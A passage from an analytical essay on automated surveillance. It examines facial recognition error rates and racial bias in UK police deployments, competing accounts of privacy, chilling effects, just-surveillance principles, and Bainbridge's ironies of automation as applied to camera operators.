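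NPL tested under favourable conditions. It took the volunteers' reference photographs on the same day as the video, whereas a police photograph may be years old. The weather was bright, and NPL had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones while approaching the camera. These conditions may explain some of the gap, and they are reason enough not to expect a rate of 89 per cent on an ordinary street.

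The Cambridge researchers found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than participants from other ethnic groups. One of them, the criminologist Matt Bland, said in Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that an offender who walks past these cameras is more likely to be identified if he is Black. False matches were very rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. Wilding and Booth report that the researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If ethnicity made no difference, at least four of the six would be Black about 4 per cent of the time.

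It is unfair that the system is more likely to miss a white man than a Black man wanted for the same offence, even though correctly identifying the Black man does him no injustice by itself. Both kinds of error therefore disadvantage Black people, who are more often falsely flagged and less often missed when they are wanted.

Essex Police paused their deployments when they received the Cambridge results. The campaign group Big Brother Watch accused the force of taking the company's claims at face value and deploying a system it had not tested, and the group's Jake Hurfurt called the episode a "fiasco". The force had relied on American tests that the supplier gave it, and it points out that until recently no national test was available. But it had also planned to set the threshold at 0.6 or above, a figure from NPL's earlier test of a different company's algorithm, NEC's NeoFace. Different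 algorithms do not score on a common scale, so a safe threshold for one is no guide to a safe threshold for another.

Essex Police resumed live facial recognition in April 2026 with the threshold still at 55. The force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that the supplier had made improvements and that the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, had advised against raising the threshold because the software would miss more dangerous offenders. It also states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That claim is too strong, because NPL did find it at thresholds of 50 and below, and the Cambridge team thought their six cases were probably not due to chance.

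### Searching the national database

The largest measured disparity is in retrospective searches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, the software behind the UK's Police National Database. With no threshold, the software placed the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. However, the test pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, which crime-scene images often are not.

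NPL then searched for people who were not in the database, so any match was false. At a threshold of 0.8, the false-positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women. The rate for white people is based on very few false matches, so the exact ratio between the groups is uncertain, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap.

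At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives, and the disparity appeared in missed matches instead. It found 98 per cent of Asian people, 91 per cent of white people and 87 per cent of Black people. Corsight's software, by contrast, detected Black men most often, so each algorithm has to be tested at each threshold to establish the direction of its bias.

A false match in such a search harms someone already in the database, who joins a list of possible suspects because he resembles the unknown person in the submitted picture. Wilding and Booth describe a man whom police arrested over a burglary in a city he had never visited, after a retrospective search confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

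The Home Office replies that it commissioned the test to help police understand and reduce bias, and that specially trained operators carry out the searches. Cognitec had released that version of the software in 2020 and had since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The software's age is a poor defence, since the Home Office was still using it. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that in 2022 the Home Office's own tests had already found more false positives among women. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it expected to bring into service in 2026.

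### What police deployments show

Police figures for live facial recognition look much better than the calculation at the start of this section, but they can mislead, because a force may count errors as a share of faces scanned or as a share of alerts. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that the Metropolitan Police gave a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent for the year to September 2025, or ten false alerts in more than three million faces. That rate does not measure what share of the alerts were wrong.

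Four sets of figures allow both calculations. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, gives the totals for Essex before the pause. He authorises the deployments, so this is the force's assessment of itself. The figures for the period after Essex resumed deployments come from a company announcement, as Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* notes, and ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) adds the number of alerts. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists each operation separately, and the table below combines five in the city centre between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026. The last row comes from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), which covers a British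 Transport Police trial.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essex, before the pause | 2,586,230 | about 350 | 4 | about 99% |
| Essex, from April 2026 | 353,000 | 173 | 0 | 100% |
| Manchester city centre | 114,484 | 55 | 0 | 100% |
| London railway stations | 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The software at the stations wrongly matched one face in 330,000, an excellent rate and close to London's. Its precision was nevertheless zero, because its only alert was false. One alert is too few to judge a system by, and the software may have missed some wanted people. Still, the contrast with Essex shows how much precision depends on whom the police are looking for and where. *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (Police Professional, 2026) reports that the British Transport Police extended the trial to the Underground in August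 2026 to see how the system performs in a different setting.

The base rate varies even within one city centre. On 5 January, Manchester's cameras raised eight alerts among 7,397 faces, or about one in 900. A week earlier, with a watchlist of similar size, they had raised 11 among 34,400, or about one in 3,100.

A system can have a false-positive rate above zero even if it has produced no false alerts. If an error has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. For the 353,000 faces in Essex, that is about one in 118,000. A false alert is also counted only if someone recognises it as false. Officers intervened after 143 of the 173 Essex alerts, and it is hard to be sure about the other 30 because nobody spoke to the people involved. Manchester's register marks three of its 55 true alerts as unconfirmed. If all three were wrong, precision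 would be 95 per cent.

The Essex force reported four false alerts before the pause. At NPL's estimated rates, its cameras should have produced about 450 with a watchlist of 18,000, or about 45 even with a list of 1,800. NPL's estimate is imprecise because it comes from seven alerts about three people. NPL's list was also half women and two-thirds Black or Asian. If a real watchlist contains few Black women, a Black woman walking past has fewer similar faces to be confused with. The force may also have failed to recognise some false alerts, though it would have to have missed a great many to explain the difference.

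Ordinary deployments provide no data on the targets that cameras miss. If the 50.7 per cent rate from Chelmsford held across the county, the Essex cameras missed about as many wanted people as they found.

Even a correct match may not be useful. Police in Essex made 120 arrests from about 350 alerts before the pause, and police in Manchester made 14 from 55. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people London's cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. But police consider some of these alerts useful, such as those that let officers check whether someone is obeying a court order. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the cameras led to 962 arrests in a year, and that more than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls.

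Eight of London's ten false alerts that year concerned Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The sample is small, but even if half the people scanned had been Black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would concern Black people by chance only about one time in 18, and Black people make up far less than half of London's population. The figures do not identify the cause. The algorithm may confuse Black faces more often, the watchlists may contain more Black people, or the police may have put the cameras where more Black people walk.

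Outsiders can check a police force's claims about accuracy only if the force publishes the details. The Metropolitan Police announced that more than 470,000 people had passed its fixed cameras in Croydon with one false alert. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, asked for the full evaluation, and the force replied that information would appear in its annual report around October 2026.

### Alerts about behaviour and weapons

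The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for thefts, fights or weapons, but a test on selected clips can hide it. Suppose that half the clips in a test show a theft, and that the software detects 90 per cent of the thefts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other clips. About 95 per cent of its alerts would be correct. In a car park where one person in 10,000 is a thief, the same error rates would produce more than 500 false alerts for every correct one. The outdoor trial of the SUBITO bag detector has this limitation, because actors performed the scenes the system was built to judge. The trial showed that the software could interpret those scenes, but not how often it would raise an alarm on a normal day at a station.

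Macnish wrote in 2012 that computers would lack ordinary common sense for the foreseeable future. Newer models can describe a video clip in plain language, so they may no longer misunderstand his example of someone tying a shoelace beside a car. Better descriptions would lower the false-positive rate, but measuring by how much requires testing the models on long stretches of uneventful footage.

Even with such footage, errors about behaviour are hard to count. A search can show whether a weapon alert was correct, although the search is itself an intrusion. But if software flags a man for loitering and he leaves when an officer approaches, nobody learns whether he was planning a theft or waiting for a friend. SPOT had the same difficulty. Software trained on its officers' judgements would repeat them, and nobody would know whether they were sound.

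### How old records produce new errors

Records of past watching can direct future watching even when the software never changes. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime. For historical reasons, police place a camera in the first district for 60 days and in the second for 40, and it leads to one arrest a day in both. The records then show 60 arrests in the first district and 40 in the second. If police divide each subsequent 100 days according to the latest totals, they will repeat the original split indefinitely. If they always send the camera to the district with the highest total, it will never return to the second district and will lead to no more arrests there. Police could avoid the mistake by comparing arrests per day of watching, which are equal, but only if someone has recorded how many days the camera spent in each district.

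Face recognition allows a similar loop through its photographs. NPL's 180,000 custody pictures showed only about 116,000 people, because some had been in custody more than once. Guidance suggests including several pictures of the same person to improve the chance of a match. So if two men are wanted for the same offence, and police have arrested one of them often and the other only once, the software may recognise the first more easily. If it does, custody staff may take another picture of him. Extra pictures also give the software more opportunities to mistake a stranger for him.

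Essex Police argue their algorithm does not target anyone, since they compile watchlists from crime data and intelligence without regard to personal characteristics. But crime data partly reflect whom the police chose to watch in the past. The force found no demographic disparity in the outcomes of its alerts, yet it does not routinely record the demographic make-up of its watchlists. Without that record, it cannot tell whether a group appears often in its alerts because of the software, the list, or the people who walked past.

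Macnish suggests that being watched might even change how people behave. Teenagers who expect shop staff to treat them as thieves whatever they do may see less reason not to steal. He calls this speculative and leaves it to empirical research. If it happened, suspicion would help cause the offences that seemed to justify it, even if the cameras recorded everything accurately.

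## Is privacy lost when only a machine looks?

Even a surveillance system that made no mistakes and treated every group alike would film and scan thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. An operator would see hardly any of them. Some judges, officials and philosophers think the rest lose no privacy, because no person has looked at them. Others think a passer-by loses some privacy as soon as the police can look at her whenever they choose.

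The American judge Richard Posner defended machine filtering after the public learned that the National Security Agency (NSA) was monitoring communications inside the United States. Posner (2005) explained in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* that computers first search the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that may have intelligence value. He argued that this search cannot invade privacy because "a computer is not a sentient being". In his view, it even protects privacy, since it keeps intelligence officers from reading most of the data.

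US intelligence officials have relied on a similar distinction. James Clapper, as Director of National Intelligence, compared the NSA's stored data to a library where officials open very few of the books. By its definition, the government had "collected" only the books that officials opened. The security writer Bruce Schneier replies in *Surveillance by Algorithm* that, by the same definition, a friend with thousands of books at home has collected only those he has read.

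### Access or control?

Posner's view resembles what philosophers call the access account of privacy, on which people lose privacy only when someone actually obtains private information about them. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends this account with a story in which he leaves his diary in a coffee shop and returns half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. She tells him she kept it shut and made sure nobody else could read it. He had no control over the diary while he was away, but he thinks his privacy is intact.

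Macnish has since applied the account to computers. *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy* (Königs, 2022) reports that he sees a significant difference between access by people and access by systems without "semantic understanding", which process information but do not grasp what it means.

On the rival control account, people lose privacy when they lose control over who can obtain the information. The philosopher Julie Inness imagines hiding under her bed from a man who is looking through her bedroom window. He sees nothing of her, so defenders of the access account have to call this only a threatened violation of privacy, while Inness thinks it is a real one. Macnish answers that the man violates a private space by looking into it, even though he learns nothing about her.

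In *Too Much Info*, Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020) distinguish two kinds of control over information. A person has "negative control" if she can stop someone who tries to get the information, and "republican control" only if nobody else is able to get it. Republican control is much harder to keep, because she loses it if a neighbour with a ladder is able to look through her upstairs window, even if he never does. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt argue that a credible control account has to explain privacy violations by the loss of negative control alone.

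### Footage that nobody watches

Suppose a council camera films a woman entering an addiction clinic. Software scans the footage for fights and weapons and flags nothing, and the council stores the footage for a year. Whether she loses any privacy depends on how privacy is defined and on what happens to the footage.

| What happens during the year | Access account | Negative control | Republican control |
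|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to open the file | No loss | No loss | Loss |
| An employee opens it, but a power cut stops the film before it plays | No loss | Loss | Loss |
| An employee watches it | Loss | Loss | Loss |

The clinic matters because Macnish holds that privacy covers only some facts about a person. A stranger who notices that Macnish wears glasses has not invaded his privacy, and the same may be true of someone who watches footage of a woman crossing the road.

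If nobody ever tries to open the file, two of the three accounts imply that she has lost no privacy. Some control theorists have moved further toward the access account. Königs notes that Menges has revised the control account so that an unread diary involves no loss of privacy. Asgarinia argues that a "source control" account covers exactly the same cases as the access account.

Königs thinks little of substance depends on the definition, and he suggests two terms, "access privacy" and "control privacy". The woman at the clinic keeps her access privacy but loses her control privacy. To test whether that loss matters in itself, he imagines a state that records everyone but has perfect safeguards. No employee can look without permission, nobody can leak the data, and no future government can misuse them. Königs admits he would still feel uneasy, but he thinks it would be irrational to object.

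The example makes a good case that collecting data is not wrong in itself. But the example depends on removing every risk, which no council can do for a real archive.

Macnish also argues that information can do harm even if nobody reads it. In another version of his story, the stranger never opens the diary, guesses from the owner's face that it contains something embarrassing, and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. A council employee who knew only that the camera faced the clinic could threaten the woman in the same way. She could not tell whether he had watched the film, so she would have to act as if he had.

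Losing control also exposes people to a risk that someone else manages. While Macnish holds his own diary, he decides whether to reveal its contents and bears the consequences. Once a stranger has it, she makes that decision and may profit from it, while he still bears the consequences. Council cameras fit this pattern less well because the woman may benefit if they make her street safer, but she still has no say in the decision. A small risk to each person can also add up across a town. If an archive covers a million people, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an employee improperly watching their footage, it will happen to about 100 of them each year.

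Posner acknowledged one danger, that officials might use private data to blackmail or intimidate their political enemies. He thought this unlikely because the American government had become "a sieve" that could not keep any secret of public interest for long. But a government this prone to leaks may also expose the private data it stores.

### The security case

Posner's argument about prevention is stronger. Detectives investigating a crime know roughly where to look, but officers trying to prevent an attack may have to piece together information from many places. Some of it may come from innocent people, such as a terrorist's neighbours who do not realise that what they know matters. Officers allowed to watch only suspects would miss it. Posner would therefore let the government search much more widely, but only to protect national security.

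Stored footage has a similar advantage. If a family reports a man missing a month after he disappeared, the police can check recordings from that time. The footage could also clear someone whom a witness has wrongly accused. Königs cites the philosopher J. S. Taylor, who argues that because police may generally obtain information about past events, the state should watch all citizens at all times and in all places. Others point to the danger of biological and nuclear weapons as a reason for surveillance. Few go as far as Taylor, but the benefits they describe are real, and a council that deleted all footage immediately would lose them.

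The amount of surveillance these benefits justify depends on the threat. An argument about preventing mass murder does not justify storing footage for a year to catch shoplifters.

The Heritage Foundation's *The State of Privacy and Security* proposes that the law focus on when the government may impose adverse consequences on citizens, backed by thorough oversight and audits. Audits could catch an employee who watches the clinic footage for fun, but they would do less for someone who avoids the clinic because of the camera.

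### When watching costs almost nothing

The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, argues that whether a computer or a human does the scrutinising is not the most important issue. How much scrutiny a government can afford may matter more.

Surveillance used to require many people. Königs cites an estimate that roughly one in 30 East German citizens served as an informer. Cameras reduced the labour of recording but not of watching. A thousand cameras produce 24,000 hours of film a day, which would take 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts to watch. Norris and Armstrong recorded about three targeted surveillances every two hours in the control rooms they studied, whereas facial recognition cameras scan thousands of faces in a single deployment.

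The shortage of labour protected some people more than others, because operators chose whom to watch partly by age and race. But it also made police choose which suspicions were worth pursuing. When watching takes almost no labour, only a rule can make them do so.

Automated filtering may increase the amount of private information that people read. An agency that collects 100 million messages and reads 1 per cent of them reads a million, ten times as many as an agency that collects 100,000 and reads them all. The computer does keep most of the data from human eyes, as Posner says, but without it the agency might never have collected so much.

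SiliconANGLE (2025) argued that language models dramatically lower the cost of searching and categorising records, and treated the AI company Anthropic's refusal to allow its models to be used in surveillance as a sign of a new kind of concern. With a model that can also interpret images, an investigator looking for a woman in a green coat could type a description instead of watching a week of film. Anthropic's refusal is evidence that a developer took such uses seriously, but not of how many police forces search this way or how well the searches work.

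A model could also combine a year of clips and write that the woman visits an addiction clinic every Tuesday. On the access account, she loses no privacy until someone reads that sentence. But reading it takes seconds, whereas finding the pattern by hand might have taken weeks, and nobody would have tried without a good reason. If the model acts on its own conclusions, for example by refusing her entry to a building, it can harm her before anyone reads the sentence.

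People can also struggle to foresee what a model will infer. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm From Inference* argues that rules on accessing, correcting and deleting data do not address a model's ability to draw sensitive conclusions. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) concludes in *Deep opacity and AI* that big-data analytics makes privacy problems worse and the remedies less effective. The woman might consent to a camera that looks for weapons without imagining that the same footage could reveal her medical history.

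### Sorting people and finding new uses

Social sorting means putting people into categories and treating them accordingly. It can be unjust even when everyone is put in the correct category. Suppose software in a shopping centre accurately picks out visitors who stay for hours without buying anything, and guards ask them to leave. Many will be homeless, old or young people with nowhere else to sit, and a more accurate system would exclude more of them.

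Elliott and Soifer (2022) identify another loss in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, where they say they think privacy matters partly because it lets people decide how to present themselves to others. Someone who wants to seem witty tells a joke, sees whether anyone laughs, and learns something about himself. If guards move a visitor along, he may never discover how the software classified him, so he can neither correct it nor learn from it.

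Function creep is the use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. A council might install cameras to find stolen cars and later use them to identify people at a demonstration. Perfect accuracy makes this worse, because police enforcing an unjust law can then find everyone who breaks it.

Königs accepts that democracies mostly use surveillance for acceptable purposes, but he gives three reasons to worry about expanding it. A democracy may decay and leave its cameras to a worse government. It may punish minor offences too harshly. And its procedures may fall short of what theories of democratic legitimacy require, so that even some current laws are illegitimate. Established democracies have also misused surveillance, as when the FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King.

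The same worry could apply to almost any power a state has, including tax records and the police, so it cannot justify abolishing every camera. It is a better argument for making misuse difficult. Deleting unmatched faces at once, as British police do, prevents a later government from searching them, but that government could still quickly load a watchlist of protesters and use the same cameras to find them.

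### Do people change what they do?

Surveillance can discourage people from doing lawful things because they fear the consequences, which researchers call a chilling effect. Macnish compares it to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching, and so behave as if he always is. This effect depends on what people believe, so machine filtering prevents it only if they know that no human is looking and trust that none will.

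The best-known test of the idea is Penney's *Chilling Effects*, which examined whether people avoided Wikipedia articles about terrorism after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the NSA's mass collection of internet data. Penney took keywords from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and found 48 matching articles, including those on dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The articles received more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney also asked 415 internet users to rate the topics, to check that people regarded them as sensitive.

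He then fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the leaks. In its simplest form, the method uses this equation:

monthly views = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *d*(*t* − *T*)*D*

Here *t* is the month, *T* is June 2013, and *D* is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards. The coefficient *c* is the sudden change in views, and *d* is the change in the monthly trend. If views were already falling steadily, *b* measures that decline, so the researcher does not mistake it for an effect of the leaks.

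*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, reports that Penney found a sudden drop in traffic of over 30 per cent. *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from Citizen Lab, the research institute where Penney was a fellow, puts the drop at nearly 30 per cent and adds that traffic fell further for topics people rated as especially sensitive. Penney modelled his study on an earlier one of Google searches by Marthews and Tucker, which found a fall of only 5 per cent.

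The Signpost points out that Penney counted only views from desktop computers, which mobile phones were gradually replacing. This shift could not easily cause a sudden drop in June 2013, but it could explain part of the long-term decline Penney also found. Motherboard's *Snowden's Surveillance Leaks Made People Less Likely to Read About Surveillance* reported his suggestion that this decline might be permanent. His data end 14 months after the leaks, which is too soon to tell.

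People may also have stopped reading about terrorism because the NSA was now the bigger story, as an article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016) suggested. The larger fall for sensitive topics counts against this explanation, since a distracted reader has no obvious reason to avoid those in particular. But it remains possible, because interest in those topics may also have depended most on news about terrorism. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney calls his findings "clear and compelling evidence" of chilling effects. They are good evidence that reading changed when the leaks appeared, but weaker evidence of why it changed.

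Experiments can separate causes better. In one, Elizabeth Stoycheff found that making people aware of surveillance significantly suppressed the expression of minority political views online, according to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*. But Festic, Buchi and colleagues, who study how data collection affects everyday communication, write that the idea of such an effect still needs a robust empirical test.

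The effect on political groups may be more serious than the effect on readers. *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance*, a Tech Policy Press article whose author also wrote a 2026 United Nations report, says that a study covering 84 countries and territories provides concrete evidence of chilling effects, and that surveillance has driven some people out of human rights work. Computer Weekly reported that the people studied included activists and journalists who had already been targeted. They can describe the harm in detail, but their experience cannot show how often cameras deter ordinary people from joining a march.

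### Judging one deployment

In a live facial recognition deployment in Victoria, police scanned about 21,500 faces and made one arrest. The deployment is a useful test of the just-war principles that Macnish sets out in *Just Surveillance?*.

Finding a dangerous person is a just cause. But Macnish excludes trivial causes, and a watchlist of more than 17,000 people may include violent offenders and people wanted for much less serious offences. The police therefore need a good reason for including each name, or at least each category of offence.

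Macnish also asks who is watching and with what authority. A regulated police force in a legitimate democracy has a strong claim to that authority, although its legal limits are a separate matter. He considers authority desirable but perhaps not strictly necessary, unlike his other principles.

Necessity requires trying less harmful methods first when they would work. If police know where a man lives, they can knock on his door instead of scanning a crowd. Cameras are easier to justify for someone who has no known address. Scanning can be necessary for one person on a watchlist and not for another, so approving the whole deployment does not establish that it is necessary for each person.

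To judge proportionality, the police have to weigh the expected benefit against the harm to everyone they scan. One arrest might justify a brief scan of 21,500 faces if the suspect was likely to hurt someone, but hardly if he had missed an appointment. They also have to decide based on what they can reasonably expect, since they can't know beforehand whom the cameras will find.

In just-war theory, discrimination means aiming at legitimate targets and sparing everyone else. Macnish argues that watching someone without any evidence of guilt clearly breaches this principle, whatever the result. If scanning a face counts as surveillance, the police breached it thousands of times in Victoria. *You Are Being Watched* (O'Hara, 2018) describes surveillance roughly as sustained attention to an individual. The police could reply, on a similar definition, that using software to check a face and then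 delete it is not surveillance.

Macnish also states the principle less strictly, as a duty to discriminate "as much as possible". Immediate deletion helps the police meet that duty, whereas storing every face for a year would not. The dispute about access and control still matters for the strict version, because someone who thinks she loses no privacy when only a machine scans her face has less reason to call the scan surveillance.

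### Cameras that stay up

These rules suit a van that parks in Victoria for a day, because someone has to choose the place, the hours and the watchlist. They are less suited to the cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon. A government starts a war and eventually ends it, but a permanent camera can stay up after the reason for installing it has gone. Macnish gives principles for starting and conducting surveillance, but none for when it has to stop.

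Judging each operation separately can also miss their combined effect. Each of the Metropolitan Police's nearly 300 deployments in 2026 might be proportionate, but together they make it hard to move around London without police software checking one's face.

The just-war tradition also reserves the power to declare war for a sovereign, but many cameras belong to companies. Macnish accepts that a legitimate state can authorize private investigators whom it regulates. He also considers Hewlett-Packard, which monitored employees' phone conversations to find the source of a leak. He thinks the company may have had a just cause, but that monitoring its entire workforce might have been disproportionate. The principles can therefore apply to companies, but a shop that scans every customer for thieves has no clear point at which to stop, unlike a company looking for the source of one leak.

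A renewal date would make permanent systems easier to judge. The police could be required to show each year what they had found with the Croydon cameras, which other methods they had tried, and why the cameras should stay. Macnish's discussion of risk is also relevant to who should decide. He draws on the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's warning about people who choose a risk and benefit from it while others bear the burden. Police who renew their own cameras are partly in that position, and an independent judge would have less to gain from approving the renewal.

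## Why does automation make the operator's job harder?

Rules about where police may put cameras do little for a passer-by whom the software mistakes for someone else, so she depends on the operator to catch the mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation can leave people with a job nobody could do well. Her argument challenges the case for partial automation, which depends on the machine making the operator's job easier.

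*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial process plants, where a control system keeps the process close to its targets and an operator takes over when it cannot. Bainbridge also drew examples from aircraft. She used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. She did not discuss surveillance, and some of her ironies apply to it better than others.

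### The work that designers leave behind

Bainbridge argued that designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble in a running plant, even though designers may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove him. She gave no figures, because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers that were hard to interpret.

The designer also fails to remove the operator completely. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. In a control room, software can discard thousands of faces that match nobody on a watchlist, but the operator has to tell a car thief from a driver who has locked himself out if the designers could not write a rule for it.

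When software takes over the easy part of an operator's job, the rest can become harder. Someone who watches a car park all day learns how drivers there normally behave, which helps him judge the odd case. If he sees only what the software flags, he has to judge the odd cases without having seen the normal ones.

Macnish argues for partial automation, in which each task goes to whichever does it better, the person or the computer. Engineers call this the "Fitts list" approach, after the psychologist Paul Fitts. Bainbridge agreed with earlier critics that such a list is not enough, because it leaves out how the person and the machine work together and how the person stays skilled and motivated.

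### Skill, knowledge and the current picture

Bainbridge's example of manual skill is moving a process from one level to another. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring an automatic system may perform like a beginner when he takes over. He is also likely to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. If a reading looks odd, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged a correction.

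Operators also find it harder to recall their knowledge of the process when they rarely use it, and they need that knowledge to work out a new strategy for an unfamiliar fault. Classroom lessons alone don't provide it, because people acquire it by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

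Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process has been doing recently. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to act immediately has very little information.

Following a suspect through a town centre on camera takes similar skill, since the operator has to know which camera covers the next corner. Recruits who only check alerts won't learn this, and they also won't know what has been happening on the cameras. If two people chase a man into a station and the software flags only the man running, these recruits will miss the chase, which an operator who had been watching might have seen.

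Being able to take over when the software fails matters less in a facial recognition van, where officers can switch it off and lose a few hours of scanning. A prison that relied on software to notice fights would have more trouble, because its staff would suddenly have to watch dozens of screens with little practice.

### Watching for what rarely happens

Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so an alarm has to do the monitoring. But someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working, and operators do not closely watch a system that has worked well for a long time. Managers can make operators write down readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

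A surveillance system that has failed can look the same to its operator as one with nothing to detect. When the British Transport Police's cameras at London stations produced no correct alerts, an operator could not tell from that alone whether the software had missed people on the watchlist or none of them had passed.

Bainbridge's source for the half-hour limit was Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who investigated why wartime radar operators missed signals. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and reporting when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. The experiment supports a decline after about half an hour, but Bainbridge's word "impossible" is too strong, since the volunteers still caught most of the signals in the second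 hour. Missing a quarter of the signals may still be unacceptable when the threat is serious.

Later experiments found that rarity causes misses even without a long watch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners do. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did. Fleck and Mitroff later found that the effect largely disappeared in their task when people could correct their last answer, so some of these misses may have been hasty key presses.

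For operators who check face alerts in deployments like those in Essex, false alerts are the rare targets. If the rare-target effect extends to comparing two faces, operators will be worst at catching the software's mistakes when it makes very few of them.

Better software could still be safer overall. Suppose one program makes 40 false matches and its operator catches 30, while a better program makes four and its operator catches none. The better program leads to four wrongful stops instead of ten, even though its operator prevented none.

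### Checking a machine that judges better

Another irony, which Bainbridge considered more serious, is that a company automates a decision because the computer makes it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that the computer is right. She called this "an impossible task". If engineers can specify the decision completely, the computer can weigh more factors, faster and more precisely, than any person can follow, so the operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for checking it.

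Face matching fits this description only in part. The operator can't retrace how the software compared two templates, but he can compare the two pictures himself. The comparison is hard because the software selects for resemblance, so a false alert usually involves a stranger who looks very like one of the thousands of people on the watchlist. A scar or a large age difference will expose some of these mistakes, but even a careful person could accept others.

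Behaviour detection fits even less well. A police force may install such software because it never gets tired, rather than because it understands people better. An operator who knows that a street performer works outside the station every Friday may judge the crowd around him better than the software does.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was among the worst kinds of work, because it is very boring but carries great responsibility, and gives people no chance to develop the abilities it demands. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual control.

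Her last irony is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their daily work gives them almost none of the practice that operators get from dealing with frequent alarms. Yet a manager who bought a reliable system to save labour may see little reason to pay for the training.

### Bainbridge's remedies and their difficulties

Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events that an operator has to notice quickly, and alarms on the alarms if necessary. But many flashing red lights confuse people. Screens could show the correct value for each reading, but operators won't watch them if the computer hardly ever fails. A computer that can calculate the correct values can also do the checking. Others had suggested adding artificial events to keep operators alert. She warned against making the computer fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop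 trusting it.

She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. A police force following this advice might choose software that reports "tried four car doors" over a slightly more accurate program that gives only a score.

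Operators could preserve their skill by controlling the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Bainbridge expected some plants to find this laughable, and said they would have to provide simulators instead. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so operators also need practice in general problem-solving. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

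A computer can also share the work with the operator, with mixed results. Bainbridge cited Ephrath and Young, who found that people controlled a single variable better by hand, but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study by Ephrath, computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. Similarly, an operator who examines every pair of faces properly saves no effort by also reading the software's similarity score.

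Bainbridge recommends that a plant shut down automatically when a fault occurs, if it can do so cheaply. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, and some reactor faults develop within seconds, too fast for anyone to respond. These cases require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The same reasoning applies to the remote-controlled gun Macnish imagines. If a mistake would kill someone and the operator has no time to check the target, the operator's presence doesn't make the system acceptable.

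### Do people lose skill when software helps them?

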